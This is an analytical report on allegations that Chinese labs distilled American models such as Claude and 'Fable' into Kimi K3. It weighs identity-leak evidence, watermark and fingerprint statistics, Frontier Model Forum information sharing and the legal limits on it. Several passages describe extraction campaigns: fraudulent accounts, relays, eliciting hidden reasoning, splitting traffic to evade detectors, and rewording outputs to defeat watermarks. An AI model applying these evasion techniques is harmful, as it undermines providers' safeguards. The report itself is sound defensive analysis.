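The agencies' claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is possible, but Moonshot would have had little time. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to the English translation of the Chinese government's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Moonshot therefore had less than seven weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them, and export controls made Fable unavailable for part of that time. Fine-tuning can be quick, so Fable could have influenced the last stage of K3's training, but it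 can't have been the basis for the whole model.

### Whether the Chinese government knew

The agencies say the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they use "likely" as Directive 203 defines it, the probability is between 55 and 80 percent, which leaves a substantial chance that the government didn't know. They don't qualify their claims about the companies' own conduct in this way.

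They cite no evidence where they make the claim, and "awareness" could mean that an official approved a campaign in advance, heard about it from a company afterwards, or read about it in the news. Beijing certainly knew of the allegations by April 2026, when its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims baseless, as GMA News reports. That kind of awareness does little to establish who is responsible.

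Other researchers have found that parts of the Chinese state are interested in distillation. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that Chinese papers describe ways to distil models while evading detection, and that many of their authors work for the military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. MyJoyOnline reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a larger Reuters review of more than 300 documents, including recruitment notices and government papers.

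This makes it very likely that someone in the Chinese government knew Chinese organisations were distilling American models. It doesn't show that officials knew about Alibaba's 5,000 accounts or Moonshot's relay. A military laboratory can train a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers without any contact with either company.

If anything, the relays suggest that the government lacked detailed knowledge. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers who were building a case-management system for a city's police, including a tool that checked people's movements against police records by national ID number. Moonshot forwarded surveillance footage that included cameras outside military facilities. A government that knew this would presumably have wanted to keep such material from reaching an American company. But one ministry may know things that the police and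 the army don't, and officials could have known about the extraction without knowing about the relays.

None of this establishes that the Chinese government directed the campaigns, and the agencies don't say that it did, so the term "China-backed" goes further than their wording.

### What the accused say

Beijing rejects the accusations as a whole. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. On 9 September, the Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds (summarised in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

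The ministry's factual objection has some merit, at least judging by the public record, because the accusers have published their conclusions without most of the evidence.

An article from China's Fudan University also questions Washington's motives. It argues that the United States has used the distillation debate to carry its domestic policy agenda into diplomacy and is preparing the ground for export controls and sanctions on models and algorithms. American officials may well want such measures, but their motives are irrelevant to whose staff used the accounts.

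TNW reports that none of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment. Their silence isn't an admission, particularly when a company faces possible sanctions and its lawyers don't know what evidence the other side holds.

DeepSeek's earlier denial that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples is more specific, but it does not cover Claude, the fraudulent accounts or any model DeepSeek has trained since. Moonshot could answer the relay allegation much more directly by letting an independent auditor examine where Kimi's servers sent customers' questions.

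## What the suspected company's model can show

Anyone can query Kimi K3, so outsiders don't need Anthropic's account records to look for signs that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. The weakest sign is an answer that gives the model's name as Claude. The strongest is a hidden statistical mark, which Anthropic would need to have placed in Claude's answers beforehand. Even a mark usually shows only that Claude's answers reached the training data, not whether Moonshot used fraudulent accounts, bought conversations from a reseller or downloaded them from a public website.

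### Models that give the wrong name

Giving another model's name does not prove that a model was distilled from it. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, which many people took as a sign of distillation, but other companies' models make the same mistake. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports how 190 models answered short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60 percent gave another model's name at least once, although the median model did so in under 1 percent of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek in another.

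A model that keeps giving the same wrong name is more suspicious. When three earlier Kimi models misidentified themselves, they claimed to be Claude 95 to 100 percent of the time. However, versions of OLMo, an open American model, claimed to be ChatGPT about as consistently, and an experiment on OLMo-3 suggests that a model can learn to do this without training on ChatGPT's answers. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that OLMo-3 claimed to be a GPT model 25.6 percent of the time before it was fine-tuned on 1,000 everyday questions with answers written by people, and 45.5 percent of the time afterward. Its original training text mentioned ChatGPT 62.8 million times, so it had probably already learned that an AI assistant is usually called ChatGPT.

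In the same experiment, the researchers removed every answer that mentioned a model or laboratory. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's remaining answers, OLMo-3 still called itself Claude 52.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent after training on the human answers. This weakens a common defence of the accused companies, that a competent distiller would simply replace "Claude" with its own model's name. OLMo-3 probably called itself Claude because it already associated Claude's way of writing with Claude's name. When the researchers rewrote Sonnet's answers in "caveman" English, the effect nearly vanished in two of the three models they tried.

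A developer can also train a model to give its own name, so a model that never claims to be Claude may still have learned from Claude's outputs.

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation by how often models misidentified themselves. Most of the team worked at Chinese institutions. Their software repeatedly reworded 50 opening prompts to get past what each model had learned to say about itself, and another model judged the answers. DeepSeek's V3 claimed to be another known model in 25 percent of attempts. The figure was 7 percent under a stricter rule that excluded prompts containing identity-related words, so the questions had evidently suggested many of the wrong answers.

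Lee and colleagues also compared base models, which have learned mainly from text, with versions that developers had further trained to follow instructions. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B gave false identities in 21 percent of attempts and the instruction-trained version in none. The researchers conclude that base models are more heavily distilled. The false identities seem more likely to come from web text, because developers often add a teacher model's answers during the later training. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate in this comparison, 29 percent, and Meta is not among the companies accused of running these campaigns.

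### How a teacher's answers arrive innocently

People post chatbot answers on forums, in code and on their own websites, and developers collect those pages with the rest of their training data. DeepSeek gave this explanation for the OpenAI answers in its base model's training data. A company can also pay people to write examples and receive ChatGPT's answers instead. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mentions this as a way a company can train on another model's output unintentionally.

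A model can also learn from a teacher model's answers indirectly. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone train on R1's outputs. If R1 had learned some of Claude's habits, a developer who trained a third model on those outputs could pass the habits on without any contact with Anthropic.

Web text explains some similarities to Claude better than others. Output from older Claude models has been accumulating online for years, but very little would be online from a model released only a few weeks before the suspected one. A habit found only in the newest Claude model would therefore be much harder to attribute to innocent training on web text than the suspected model calling itself "Claude".

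### Similar answers

A distilled model may also resemble its teacher in how it writes and sets out an argument. Lee and colleagues used a model to score, from 1 to 5, how similar various models' answers were to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, DeepSeek's V3 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored only 4.24.

As a check on the score, a small Qwen model was trained on answers from the evaluation data. Its score rose with each training pass, going from 3.55 after the first to 4.22 after the third on one set of questions. This shows that imitation raises the score, but a model might also score high without it, since two companies can independently train their models to write tidy, polite answers with numbered steps.

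*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful comparison for models that handle images as well as text. The suspect and several reference models answer the same questions. Software measures how likely the teacher would be to give each answer, using the teacher's internal score for every token. For each question, it subtracts the reference models' score from the suspect's. A suspect that learned from the teacher should produce mostly positive differences.

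The method uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For example, if there are eight questions and the only negative difference is also the smallest, the positive ranks add up to 35 out of a possible 36. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, a sum of at least 35 would occur in 2 of 256 cases, or about 0.8 percent.

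The provider doesn't need to prepare anything for this test, but the result depends on which reference models are used. If the suspect and the teacher both write long, formal answers and the references write short ones, a shared style could look like a relationship. For a closed model such as Claude, the test also needs internal scores that outsiders can't see, so Anthropic would have to run it or let an auditor do so.

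### A mark hidden in the teacher's text

A provider can get much firmer evidence if it adds a watermark, a statistical pattern, to its model's text in advance. Sander and colleagues tested whether this pattern carries over to a student model trained on that text.

Before the teacher model generates each token, the watermarking software combines the two preceding tokens with a secret key. It uses the result to select a new, random-looking quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes those tokens more likely. A reader can't see the pattern, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

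A student model trained on this text becomes slightly more likely to produce green tokens after the same pairs of tokens. This bias is usually too small to detect in its ordinary answers, so Sander and colleagues fed the student marked text and checked, at each point, whether the token it rated most likely to come next was on the green list.

The null hypothesis is that the student did not train on text marked with this key. If that is true, its predictions are unrelated to the lists, and each is green with probability *γ*, the share of the vocabulary on a list. The test statistic *S* is the number of green tokens among *N* predictions. It then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin, and the p-value for an observed count *s* is:

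*p* = P(*S* ≥ *s*) = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *γ*ⁱ × (1 − *γ*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, adding the terms from *i* = *s* to *N*

Sander and colleagues used a *γ* of 0.25 and scored 225,000 tokens, so an innocent model should produce about 56,250 green ones. If a suspect model produced 57,150, or 25.4 percent, the count would be 4.4 standard deviations above the expected one, and *p* would be about 6 in a million. This is the chance that an innocent model would produce at least that many green tokens, not the chance that the suspect is innocent.

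The calculation is valid only if the tokens are independent of one another. Sander and colleagues therefore counted each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once. They also skipped combinations that had already appeared in the text the student could see, because a model may copy a marked phrase. In the version of the test that used only a model's answers, these precautions raised the average p-values for innocent models from below 10⁻³⁰ to 0.42 and 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

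### How much marked text the test needs

The student in the main experiment was a small Llama model, fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Sander and colleagues varied the share of pairs that came from the marked teacher.

| What the provider has | With the student's weights | With only its answers |
|---|---|---|
| The exact marked text the student trained on | 1% marked: *p* below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked: *p* below 10⁻¹⁰ |
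| No record of that text | 5% marked: *p* below 10⁻⁵ | About 10% marked: *p* below 10⁻⁵ |

The weights are the internal numbers that a developer publishes when it releases an open model, as Moonshot did with K3. Accurate records from fraudulent accounts also help a great deal. With 5 percent of the training data marked, *p* was below 10⁻³⁰ when a tenth of the provider's saved text had gone into training, but only about 10⁻⁶·⁵ when a hundredth had. A provider that links accounts well can therefore run a much stronger test on the finished model.

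A company with good records may not need a watermark. Membership inference tests check whether a model was trained on particular text, for instance by measuring whether it predicts that text unusually well. Sander and colleagues found that such a test can also reach 10⁻³⁰, but only if the tester has the student model's weights and knows precisely what text it was trained on. Anthropic says it recorded more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot, so it could try this on K3, but it would have to guess which exchanges Moonshot used and whether Moonshot rewrote them first.

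### What weakens the mark

Sander and colleagues identified several things that make the mark harder to detect:

- Further training. A second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened *p* from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.
- Lighter training. Adjusting only a small set of added numbers, instead of the whole model, weakened it from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻¹¹.
- A green list that depends on more preceding tokens. With one token, *p* was about 10⁻⁴⁴. With four it was about 0.04, because far fewer combinations recur in the training text.
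- The wrong language. A student trained on marked English text gave much weaker results when the team tested it in other languages.

A distiller could also weaken a watermark by rewording the answers before training on them. Code is harder to watermark than conversation because there are often few sensible choices for the next token, and coding answers are one of the main things these campaigns collect. Watermarking would also fail to detect a laboratory that uses Claude only to grade its own model's attempts, because that model never trains on Claude's text.

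Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed a mark that students absorb more readily. It adapts the method described earlier for writing answers that harm a student, but here the provider wants to leave a trace without spoiling the answers. The ordinary watermark raises the score of every green token equally. The new one uses a small stand-in for the student and changes each token's score in proportion to:

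Δ = *q* × (*g* − *L*)

Here *q* is the stand-in's probability for the token, *g* is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it isn't, and *L* is the stand-in's total probability for all green tokens. A green token with a probability of 40 percent gets 400 times the boost of one with 0.1 percent. The method therefore gives the largest boosts to words the student might plausibly have written anyway.

To detect the mark, Xu and colleagues average the student's probability of choosing a green token over *n* contexts. From this average, *ḡ*, they calculate a p-value of exp(−2*n*(*ḡ* − *γ*)²), which is a deliberately cautious upper limit. With 225,000 contexts and an average of 25.4 percent, the p-value is about 0.0007, more than a hundred times the figure from the binomial calculation.

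In a test on school maths problems, the new mark lowered the typical p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 while leaving the teacher at least as accurate as the ordinary watermark did. This is progress, but a p-value of 0.01 is still weak support for a public accusation. At that threshold, someone testing 190 innocent models could expect to accuse about two of them.

Even a tiny p-value doesn't rule out that the company's model picked up the mark innocently. If Anthropic marked all of Claude's text with one key, web pages that quote Claude would carry the mark too. A provider could reduce this problem by using a separate key for accounts it already suspects. Finding that key's mark in a company's model would connect the model to those accounts, although the company might still have bought the answers from whoever ran them.

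### Kimi K3 and Fable

On 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. According to Johnson, Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration also defended open-weight models that week. To oppose such distillation while supporting open-weight models, the administration needs a way to tell a distilled open model from one that a company developed fairly.

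If Bessent meant statistical watermarks, the government could have very strong evidence. But he may have used "watermarks" loosely, to describe a model that calls itself Claude or writes like Claude. No US official appears to have published a test result. Xu and colleagues wrote earlier in the year that companies lacked statistically grounded ways to support claims of distillation.

Independent researchers have found some signs of Claude in K3. For *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, researchers asked K3 ten times on 17 July who it was. Six answers were Kimi and four were Claude. By 20 July, K3 no longer gave Claude as an answer, probably because Moonshot had changed the service. Such a change would not indicate guilt, because an innocent company would want to fix this embarrassing mistake just as quickly.

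According to the same article, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that when he supplied the beginning of K3's reply, K3 could complete it with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models don't describe themselves this way, so ordinary chat transcripts are an unlikely source. The names could have come from API records, but developers also put them in public code. The Qwen and GPT models he used for comparison never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each. However, most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to a single wording of the question.

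K3's writing habits point in a different direction. The researchers counted a few phrases in answers to questions that rewarded lying.

| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| "Genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

K3 is closer to GPT-5.2 on all three habits. The researchers chose these habits by hand, so the comparison is rough. Greenblatt similarly found that K3's descriptions of its values are somewhat like Claude's, but that its reasoning reads more like that of OpenAI's models.

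Together, these findings make it likely that K3's training data included text from or about Claude. They provide very little evidence about Fable, because the version name that K3 produced belongs to an Opus model from November 2025 and the style comparison used Sonnet. Anthropic's account records are better evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on purpose, but its published findings on Moonshot also concern Opus.

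Moonshot's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Shen (2026) reports his reply in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, along with posts by several AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

The timeline in Xian's joke starts too late, because Anthropic first released Fable in June. The joke also doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable in a late round of fine-tuning. Moonshot could settle more of the question by letting an auditor search K3's training data for Fable's answers.

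### How much distillation explains

The US agencies' phrase "critical core" implies that the accused companies could not have built comparable models without American outputs. Anthropic similarly argues that outsiders mistake the results of distillation for independent innovation.

Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions against companies that commit fraud on an industrial scale, thinks distillation explains less of China's AI progress than many people in Washington believe. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot itself developed its method for coordinating groups of agents. He expects ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

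Wildeford and Bearman also want sanctions, but in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* they call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed". Another model's answers can interact badly with a laboratory's existing training data and don't always improve the model trained on them, so using them well takes research skill. They still worry that distillation makes Chinese companies look more independent than they are, and compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead.

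K3 shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. It scored 57 on a broad index of AI performance, against 60 for Fable and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot also changed the model's internal design so that later layers could draw directly on the outputs of earlier groups of layers. In its experiments, a model built this way matched a standard one while using 20 percent less computing power for training. Moonshot could not have achieved this gain simply by training on Claude's answers. But neither the gain nor the evidence of distillation explains how K3 came within three points of Fable.

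The direct way to measure how much distillation contributed would be to train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers. Only the company could do this for a model like K3, and it would be very expensive. The closest public substitute is a set of small maths experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, in which distillation gave student models a head start that lasted through reinforcement learning.

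If most of the model's improvement comes from the company's own reinforcement learning, a head start could be important without being the core of the company's work. The public evidence supports this kind of contribution better than it supports the agencies' phrase.

The next models from the accused companies may be a better test of whether the companies depend on Claude's answers. If they do, and Anthropic's new defences work as well as it estimates, their models should start to fall further behind. Zhipu's missed release in November may be an early sign, if the anonymous account of the delay is right. A single release won't be conclusive, because chip shortages could also cause delays, and a company that kept pace might have got its answers elsewhere.

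## How AI companies share findings with one another

According to Anthropic, Zhipu had another American lab's model solve its hacking challenges and had Claude grade the solutions. Neither task looks much like producing training data on its own. The other lab would have seen accounts working through security exercises, as students and security firms do, and Anthropic would have seen accounts asking Claude to grade answers, which is a routine way to test a model.

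The two companies could have combined their evidence. Each grading request presumably contained an answer that the other laboratory's model had written, so Anthropic could have sent the laboratory a few distinctive passages to look up in its logs. Several exact matches on long answers would be much better evidence than a shared network address. Anthropic says in its September report that it shared intelligence with industry partners "where appropriate", but doesn't say whether it contacted this laboratory.

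Splitting a campaign across providers also makes it harder for each one to notice. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies do this to avoid detection at any single point. An operator who moves half its requests to a second provider roughly halves its share of the traffic at the first. In tests of Liu, Guo and Dong's batch detector, reducing that share from a tenth of the prompts to a twentieth made the detector miss two in five batches instead of one in 16.

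### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Only members could take part, and the stated purpose was to manage risks to national security and public safety.

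The announcement doesn't mention distillation. The agreement's category of threats covers unauthorised access to models and manipulation of them. A campaign that uses stolen API keys or tricks a model into revealing hidden reasoning fits this category, but a competitor that buys ordinary answers under its own name and trains on them fits less clearly.

On 23 February 2026, the day Anthropic made its first detailed accusations, the Frontier Model Forum published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper on extraction methods. Six weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) gave the first report that members were using the Forum to share information about actual attempts, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to the fuller text in The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed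 that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

Some later accounts made the arrangement sound more official. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the cooperation, says the three companies "announced" a plan to detect Chinese theft and report on it publicly. Bloomberg reported neither an announcement nor a plan to publish anything.

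The article from Fudan University objects that detecting distillation was never part of the Forum's publicly stated agenda. That is a fair description of the 2025 agreement, although the February paper had made the Forum's interest public before Bloomberg's story appeared. The objection has some force because a channel that the companies set up for public safety now also helps to protect their revenue. Bloomberg cites an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit.

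The agreement restricts how recipients can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security, including improving detection systems, profiling attackers and testing a company's own models for weaknesses. None mentions closing a customer's account, though better detection will often lead to account closures.

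### What one company can usefully send another

The Forum doesn't appear to have published its rules for handling technical evidence, so outsiders have to infer them from ordinary cybersecurity practice. The sender first chooses its indicators, which are pieces of evidence that another company can search for. David Bianco, a security analyst, argued in 2013 that the most valuable indicators are those an attacker finds hardest to change. The table applies his idea to fake-account campaigns. Its lifetimes are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have published measurements for these campaigns.

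| Indicator | Likely useful life | Innocent customers it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Network address of a rented home connection | Hours or days | The household, or other users of the proxy |
| Payment card | Until the bank cancels it | The victim of the card theft |
| Prompt template | Until the operator rewords it | Users of an app with similar wording |
| The pattern in which software rotates accounts | Until the operator rewrites the software | Companies that rotate their own keys |
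| A technique for extracting reasoning | Until the provider fixes the fault | Very few |

The information in the last row is the easiest to share, because the company receiving it can test its own model for the same fault without learning anything about the sender's customers.

Payment card numbers are harder to share. A company could run each one through a hash function, which always turns the same number into the same code, and send only the codes. But the first six digits of a typical 16-digit card number identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, so anyone who knows the issuer can use a computer to try the billion possible numbers quickly. Private set intersection is safer because two companies exchange encrypted values and learn only which entries they have in common. Many merchants don't store full card numbers, though. They keep a code issued by their payment processor, and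 that code may be different for each merchant, so the processor may be the only company that can easily tell that one card paid for accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Labelling, testing and expiry

The sender then marks the information to show who else may see it. Security teams usually use the Traffic Light Protocol, which runs from red, for named individuals only, through amber and green to clear, for anyone. The agencies' September advisory is marked clear. The recipient could share a list of addresses marked amber with its staff and with clients who need it, while a stricter version of amber keeps the list inside the company. The labels restrict who can see the information but not how they use it, so an agreement like the Forum's has to set limits on use separately.

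Anthropic's handling of the Chinese dating-app studio is a good public example of sharing different findings with different recipients, none of whom needed everything. The studio used Claude, another company's small model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic published technical details, gave Apple and Google the names of the studio's app-store publishers and details of how the apps evaded review, and gave the other AI companies its findings about how the studio had used their models.

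A company that receives an indicator should test it before blocking anyone. Suppose Anthropic sends OpenAI a narrow range of virtual card numbers that a campaign has used. OpenAI finds 6,000 accounts with cards in that range, but 5,700 of them opened months before the campaign and look ordinary. Banning all 6,000 would be a mistake. If 240 of the other 300 accounts also sent the campaign's prompt template, OpenAI has good reason to investigate those 240. It could also run the indicator for a few days without blocking anyone and have reviewers check a sample of the matches.

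The company that receives an indicator should report the result to the sender, which otherwise has no way to learn that the indicator was useless or was catching the wrong people. The sender should also say when the indicator stops being valid, because a network address used by a proxy one month may belong to a family the next. STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, has fields for the expiry date and the sender's confidence in the indicator.

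Delay is a serious problem in ordinary threat intelligence too. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading security companies. For the 22 hacking groups that both companies tracked, only 2.5 to 4 percent of the indicators on average appeared in both feeds, and those reached the second feed about a month after the first. Each company had evidence that the other lacked, which is a reason to share. But a transfer station can replace banned accounts within hours, so a month-old list of its accounts would be nearly useless for blocking. The list could still help investigators connect old activity to a new campaign.

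### Cloud companies and resellers

A cloud company that sells access to Claude knows who pays the bill and may know what else that customer runs on its cloud, while Anthropic may know neither. Anthropic may not see the prompts either, since Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its service for running hosted models, that the companies that built the models cannot see their conversations. In that case, Anthropic can't look for extraction templates itself, but Amazon could run a detector on Anthropic's behalf and act on what it finds without handing over any conversations.

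Proxy networks spread their traffic over third-party clouds as well as Anthropic's own API. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI laboratories. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell Claude through their clouds, are also Forum members. However, the Forum's list of companies in its sharing pilot includes Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and doesn't show whether anyone from the cloud businesses takes part.

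Aggregators could have an even better view, because they sell several companies' models. If Zhipu had bought both its solver and its grader through the same aggregator, that aggregator's logs would have contained both halves of the work. But aggregators earn more when customers send more requests, which gives them a reason not to look too closely. An honest aggregator with a registered business might still cooperate to keep its access to Claude, but a Taobao seller whose whole business depends on evading Anthropic's rules has no such reason.

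The Forum also leaves out at least one company whose models the agencies describe as targets. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to Congress in June, lists six members, and xAI, which makes Grok, is not among them. In February, the Forum said in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that it planned to try sharing information with other leading AI companies, and in May it was still working on this.

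### Whether sharing has worked

The Forum says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and that this led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gives no figures for distillation, such as the number of accounts one member found with another's help. Anthropic credits its own new methods for the large fall in harvested data that it reported in October. Sharing may have helped it develop those methods, but Anthropic didn't mention sharing when it announced the result.

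OpenAI's July case is the closest there is to a public test of this sharing, but it is hard to interpret. According to Johnson, OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had shared information with groups such as the Forum. OpenAI also called the operators' method novel. But Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same kind of technique on Claude, in campaigns it measured between May and July. If Anthropic already understood the technique by June, a quick warning might have let OpenAI fix the fault before the campaign against its own models began. Anthropic may equally have worked it out only afterwards. Neither company has said when it discovered the technique or when it told the other.

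Banks have shared findings with one another for much longer than AI companies have. In 1999 they set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), whose members exchange warnings about fraud and hacking. In June 2013, Microsoft worked with FS-ISAC, other banking groups and the FBI to cut off more than 1,400 networks of hijacked computers running Citadel, a program that stole banking passwords. Microsoft blamed Citadel for losses of over half a billion dollars.

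The operation succeeded, but it also did some damage. A Swiss researcher who runs abuse.ch, a project that tracks malicious software, complained that Microsoft had seized hundreds of web addresses that researchers had already taken from the criminals and were using to identify victims. The case doesn't show how much fraud the banks' everyday information sharing prevents, which is much harder to measure than the number of networks shut down.

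AI companies could copy the banks' procedures fairly easily, but their legal position is more delicate. When Anthropic and OpenAI share evidence about Moonshot, they are discussing a company that competes with both of them, whereas the criminals behind Citadel did not compete with the banks.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Exchanging information about fraud is not automatically such an agreement. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), builders had reserved cement from several manufacturers for the same job. When prices rose, a builder could take delivery from all of them at the old price, getting far more cement than the job needed. The manufacturers exchanged details of these contracts to catch the practice, and the Supreme Court found nothing unlawful in sharing information to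 prevent fraud. The builders' practice is quite similar to a campaign split across several AI providers. But later decisions read the case narrowly, and it doesn't allow competitors to exchange prices just because somebody has cheated them.

In an April 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. FDD points out that this leaves companies exposed if what they share reveals business details or affects pricing. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that a suspected reseller holds 400 subscriptions, uses a particular proxy, and negotiated a 15 percent discount. The proxy is an ordinary threat indicator, but Anthropic should leave out the discount because it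 is competitive information that OpenAI doesn't need.

An agreement to act is legally riskier than an exchange of evidence. If OpenAI receives an indicator, checks it and bans an account under its own rules, it has made its own decision. But if six companies agree not to serve a particular customer, that customer could call the agreement a group boycott. The statement doesn't bind courts, so a company that loses access could sue even if the government saw nothing wrong.

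The Forum says its procedures ensure compliance with antitrust law, but its director, Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and added that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". FDD wants the two agencies to issue a new opinion. It also wants the government to speed up a planned information-sharing centre for AI companies. A US official said in February that there was no timeline for the centre.

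### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a federal law, already gives companies stronger protection than the 2014 statement. It shields them from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators" if they follow its rules, and it exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. It does not permit boycotts or exchanges of prices or customer lists.

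As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force until 11 December unless Congress extends it again (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. Congress has already let the Act lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A long renewal is stuck in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). If the Act lapses again, information that companies had already shared under it would stay protected, but information shared during the lapse would not.

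It's less clear how far the Act covers distillation. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. The definition excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or of a consumer licence. The exclusion doesn't mention commercial terms, but a breach of those counts as a cybersecurity threat only if it meets the main definition.

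| Conduct | Is it probably a cybersecurity threat? |
|---|---|
| A subscriber trains a model on answers, against consumer terms | No, the Act excludes it |
| A business does the same under its own name | Doubtful, because it had permission to receive the answers |
| An operator opens accounts under false names | Arguable, because it used deceit to get access but may have received only ordinary answers |
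| An operator uses stolen API keys | Yes, because the access is unauthorised |
| An operator tricks a model into revealing hidden reasoning | Yes, because the reasoning was confidential |
| A laboratory buys saved conversations | Doubtful, because the buyer may never touch the provider's systems |

No court seems to have applied the definition to distillation, so these are readings of the text. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to act on. FDD suggests that Congress amend the 2015 Act to cover cooperation between AI companies explicitly. Until then, a company that wants the Act's protection should share evidence of stolen keys or bypassed safeguards rather than rely on a breach of its terms.

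### Privacy law and customer contracts

Before sharing an indicator under the 2015 Act, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. This could take a lot of work in a case like Moonshot's relay, where an exchange might contain the operator's template followed by a Kimi customer's passwords. The company should remove the passwords before sharing the template, which other companies could use.

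The Act doesn't override European law, under which email addresses are usually personal data and network addresses often are. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, preventing fraud and protecting networks are legitimate reasons to process such data, but a company can use only what it needs for that purpose. A company could more easily justify sending OpenAI 50 addresses from a confirmed campaign than the sign-in history of all its users in Singapore.

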